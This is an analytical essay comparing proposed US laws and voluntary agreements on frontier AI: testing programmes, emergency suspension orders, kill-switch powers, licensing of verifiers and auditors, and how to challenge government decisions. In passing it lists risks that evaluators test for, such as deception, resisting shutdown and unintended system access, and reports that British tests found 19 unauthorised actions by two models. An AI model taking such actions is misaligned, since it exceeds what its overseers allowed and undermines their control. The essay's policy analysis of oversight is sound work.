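Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of models above the same 10^26 threshold to join a Department of Energy testing programme. On request, they would have to hand over whatever the programme needed, potentially including code, training data and weights. No one could release a covered model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

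Under the bill, the department would test a model and give the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release and no deadline for the report, and it provides no appeal.

Without a pass mark, officials would have no grounds to fail a model, but they might still be able to delay its release. A developer may release a model only while it is complying with its duty to "participate", which the bill does not define. A company could argue that it had participated once it handed over the weights, but if officials held that participation lasts until the tests are finished, the company would have to wait with no end date. The department could also keep asking for more material, and few companies would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day by launching while a request was outstanding.

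The programme would collect data on the likelihood of loss of control, deception and use by foreign adversaries, as well as a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. Evaluators can test whether a model resists being shut down, but it is hard to see how they could test its effect on the labour market before anyone has used it. The bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out, so a backlog would be likely.

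The department could propose a new definition of which systems are covered, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The tests would be classified, and the department could change them without asking Congress. A developer would therefore know whether its model was covered but might not know what the current test measured.

In June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter listed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

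### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would require developers to publish safety reports before releasing new frontier models and to undergo audits by organisations licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Each violation would cost $1 million. Some in the industry objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to sharing their data.

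The office of Representative Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, as part of the same framework. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time the model is released, but the developer would not have to wait for approval. Section 8, on emergency orders, would let the government hold a model back.

The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the bill, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with a biological weapon.

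The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It would have 10 days after receiving the order to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of that request. The secretary would also have to show the developer the information behind the order. A provisional order would end within 45 days, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

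A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding. The secretary could issue one only while the provisional order was still in force and, if the developer had asked for a hearing, only after ruling on it.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 June and the developer asks for a hearing on 3 June. A ruling is due by 3 July. If the secretary rules against the developer on 3 July and issues a final order the same day, the model stays off the market until 1 October, 122 days after the provisional order. If the secretary has still not ruled by 16 July, the provisional order ends and the secretary can no longer issue a final one.

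Officials would therefore lose by delaying, which is unusual among AI schemes. As with deemed approval, a dangerous model could end up on the market because officials ran out of time, and the secretary could not suspend it again without materially different facts. But the secretary controls the hearing, and 45 days is enough to gather evidence for a 90-day order.

The bill puts no limit on renewals, so a series of final orders could last for years. Each order would require a new finding by the secretary, based on current facts, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Every order would also have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once they were met. A developer could apply to have an order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. In June, Anthropic had no stated conditions to meet and no date for an answer.

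The main gap is that a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court before a final order, except on constitutional grounds. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so it could have begun and ended as a provisional order without any court reviewing whether the evidence was adequate. The bill requires the secretary to send provisional orders to congressional committees within three days, but not to publish them.

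The bill handles changes in criteria less well than it handles deadlines. If the Commerce secretary has published methods for assessing a danger, a final order must include an assessment that uses them, and the secretary must report changes in those methods to Congress. But the secretary does not have to publish any methods, and neither requirement applies if none are published.

| | 2024 Senate bill | 2025 Senate bill | FRONTIER Act emergency orders |
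|---|---|---|---|
| Decision deadline | 90 days from acceptance of notice | None | 30 days to rule on a hearing request; 45 days in all for a provisional order |
| Effect of missing it | None stated | No deadline to miss | Order ends |
| Who may change the criteria | Under secretary, within five kinds of risk | Energy Department for tests; Congress for which systems are covered | Commerce secretary, who reports changes in published methods |
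| Appeal | Second review; appeal to the Commerce secretary | None | Hearing; federal court after a final order |
| Latest status | Defunct | In Senate committee | In House committees |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in early September. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, as the 2024 bill did.

### Could the June suspension happen again?

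Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action taken on that ground would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue to stop it. The provision appears to be a response to the export-control letter Anthropic received.

The rule might not have stopped that letter, though, because it applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason, and Commerce cited national security and military intelligence. Officials who wanted to avoid the 45-day limit could describe the danger as less than catastrophic. The rule would also do little about requests like the one to stage the release of GPT-5.6. A court could declare such a request unenforceable, but the White House had not claimed it was enforceable, and OpenAI complied anyway.

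The definition of catastrophic risk would also have changed the argument over the Amazon report. It excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic's main defence, that other AI models could produce the same results, would not fit that exclusion. The company could still have argued that the definition counts help with a cyberattack only if that help "is not publicly available".

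A second bill introduced the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. The office of Representative Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, complains that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers that defied an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

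This is not a licence to release a model either. TechRepublic describes the orders as coming after catastrophic incidents, though Lieu's office refers more broadly to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". An order that can only follow an incident is less likely to hold back a harmless model, but it comes too late to protect the first victims. The bill's coverage can also change, because its text requires the department to redefine the covered companies and technology by rule every year.

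The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises action against an imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly refers to section 8. A developer facing a Homeland Security shutdown order could argue that only Commerce could issue such an order, and the two departments could lose time settling that question during an emergency.

### Arguments over requiring a licence

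ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the Kill Switch Act, wants much stronger powers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence would cover models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US bills. The applicant would have to explain how it would reduce the risks and shut the system down.
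- A compute licence would cover large data centres and cloud providers, which would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were.
- An application licence would cover products that use a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the product did not significantly increase the model's abilities.

ControlAI bases its argument on warnings by leading scientists and company heads that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Existing commitments are voluntary, it argues, so nothing forces a company to stop when a risk becomes unacceptable. It wants a permanent ban on some systems, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks. Anyone who accepts this view will consider a few months' delay minor compared with the risk. This view also explains why ControlAI would require the first licence before training.

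ControlAI's proposal has no deadline for a decision and no appeal. An AI Safety Board, advised by scientists, would set the thresholds and could order shutdowns. Automatic approval would keep minor products out of the queue, but someone would have to decide whether an increase in abilities was significant. Chinese officials face the same question when a company retrains a registered model.

One argument against licensing is that it rarely stays within its original limits. Chemical Facility Security News calls even the Hawley and Blumenthal bill a "de facto regulatory scheme", because of its information demands and penalties, and considers it certain to grow into active regulation. There is some support for this fear in the bill, which requires the Department of Energy to recommend licensing requirements within 360 days and to develop options that include nationalisation. But such growth is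 not certain, because Congress would still have to turn the recommendations into law, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A licence also makes every developer wait, while an emergency order affects only the model that causes concern. That is a good reason to prefer emergency orders for models that stay on their developers' servers, but a poor one for open models, which nobody can recall. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act before an open model's release, but the developer's public report might not appear until the day of release. A licence required only for open models above some level of danger would address this problem and exempt most releases, though it would burden the developers already at a disadvantage under the secret US framework.

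The Congressional Research Service leaves the choice between voluntary review and mandatory testing open, as one for Congress to consider.

### Licensing the evaluators

The licence proposed in the FRONTIER Act is for evaluators. An "independent verification organization", or verifier, would need one from a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Every "very large" developer would have to hire a licensed verifier. A developer is "very large" if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

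The verifier would judge whether the company's safety policies and practices keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over a draft before the government saw it. METR had no such protection when OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The company would have 14 days to say how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The company would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

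Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal to date. He likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because methods can then improve as models change. The drawback is that each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence. Two companies with similar models could therefore face different tests, and a company could choose the verifier whose methods suited it best.

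The verifier's independence would depend heavily on rules that the under secretary has yet to write, which must cover conflicts of interest, funding sources and independence from the AI industry. The bill itself is stricter about a separate annual audit, which checks whether a company follows its own published policies. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The bill does not expressly impose equivalent restrictions on verifiers, who have the harder job of judging whether the policies are good enough.

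The main sanction for a verifier is losing its licence. The under secretary must revoke it if, for example, the verifier loses its independence, departs from its plan or uses obsolete methods. The same applies if a model the verifier approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company did not carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report every weakness they find. Drug reviewers may have a similar incentive to be cautious, because the victims of a bad approval are visible. Companies would presumably prefer reports that list fewer weaknesses. The bill does not prevent a company from hiring another verifier after a harsh report, though the company would still have to publish that report.

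The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, but no deadline for deciding a verifier's application. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first one with capacity to take them on. An administration that disliked outside verification could therefore postpone it indefinitely by leaving applications undecided. A would-be verifier could sue over the delay, but its case would be weak without a statutory deadline. The separate annual audit would still begin one year after the bill became law.

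### State audits and the White House Accord

Illinois already requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The two approaches complement each other, since mandatory audits are worth little without a check on who can perform them, and validated auditors have little influence if no one has to hire them.

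Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of safety disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. A duty to undergo an audit, like the one in Illinois, clearly falls within these areas. California's process might survive insofar as it regulates auditors instead of developers. Because the bar applies to "new" obligations, it is unclear whether it would affect laws already in force. The bill does not delay the bar until federal verification begins, so if the under secretary were slow to license verifiers, developers could escape state audits for years before the strongest federal check replaced them.

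The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also relies on outside auditors. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor. The agreement covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to other systems. It suggests only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

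On 3 December the government and the companies agreed on dates, as CNA reported:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditor will therefore be in place up to a month before the minimum standards that it will presumably check. This is useful if the auditor helps to write them, but a company can also choose its auditor before either side knows how demanding the work will be. The audited companies will meet regularly to set standards, so they will help decide what the auditors look for. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged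 coordination to slow development.

The Accord has no accreditation for auditors and no penalty for missing a date. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. An independent committee can force out a careless executive, but its members answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a launch is late.

### The order in which governments test

A developer that works with more than one government also has to decide which evaluator gets the model first. The British tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which uncovered 19 unauthorised actions, show why a second evaluator is useful. But if American agencies insist on finishing their tests before anyone else starts, either the second evaluator has less time or the release is delayed. Running two 30-day evaluations one after the other, instead of at the same time, adds 30 days.

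American agencies have some reason to test a model before other governments do when its hacking abilities are unknown, because each additional copy or account gives thieves another target. This reason is weaker when the other government is a close ally that has tested similar models, and when the developer can give both governments access through its own servers.

None of the three bills in the table sets an order. The FRONTIER Act's limits on government action protect a model's development, deployment and internal use, but they would probably not help the foreign evaluator because the bill doesn't count access mainly for evaluation as deployment. An American official could ask a developer to keep a model from a foreign institute for another month without issuing an emergency order or giving public reasons.

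### Remedies for late, altered and lax verdicts

Developers would have had the clearest case against a late decision under the 2024 bill, which set a 90-day deadline and did not exempt the office from the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer whose review ran past 90 days could have asked a court to order a decision. A developer could also go to court under the 2025 bill, but that bill sets no deadline for the court to enforce. A late report from a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would do less damage, since the developer could release its model in the meantime.

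Changed verdicts are harder to contest. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier may decide that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds because of new information, new abilities in the model or important changes to it. It must then file a new report within seven days. These grounds are reasonable, but "new information" could cover almost anything. The company can reply in writing but cannot appeal to the under secretary, who can choose whether to order another assessment to check the findings. None of the bills has an equivalent of the FDA's special protocol assessment, in which the evaluator agrees in advance on what the applicant must show.

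The public would have much less recourse against a lax verdict. Under the 2024 bill, officials could have skipped a model's review, and only the developer could have appealed. Under the 2025 bill, the tests would be classified and the reports would go to developers. A member of the public who thinks an auditor hired under the Accord is too lenient can complain to the company or the press.

The FRONTIER Act offers the public more. People could read the redacted reports and file their own reports of safety incidents, though the under secretary would have to review only developers' incident reports. If a company redacted too much, federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review, but journalists and researchers could not. The state attorneys general could also sue developers that broke the reporting and verification rules. They are probably the public's best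 protection if federal officials lose interest, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would block or suspend theirs.

People harmed by a model would find it very hard to sue the verifier that had approved it. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence of that misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be liable. The immunity makes some sense, since few organisations would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it covers carelessness as well as honest error, and a hospital that lost its records in an AI-driven attack could recover nothing from a verifier that had ignored the warning signs.
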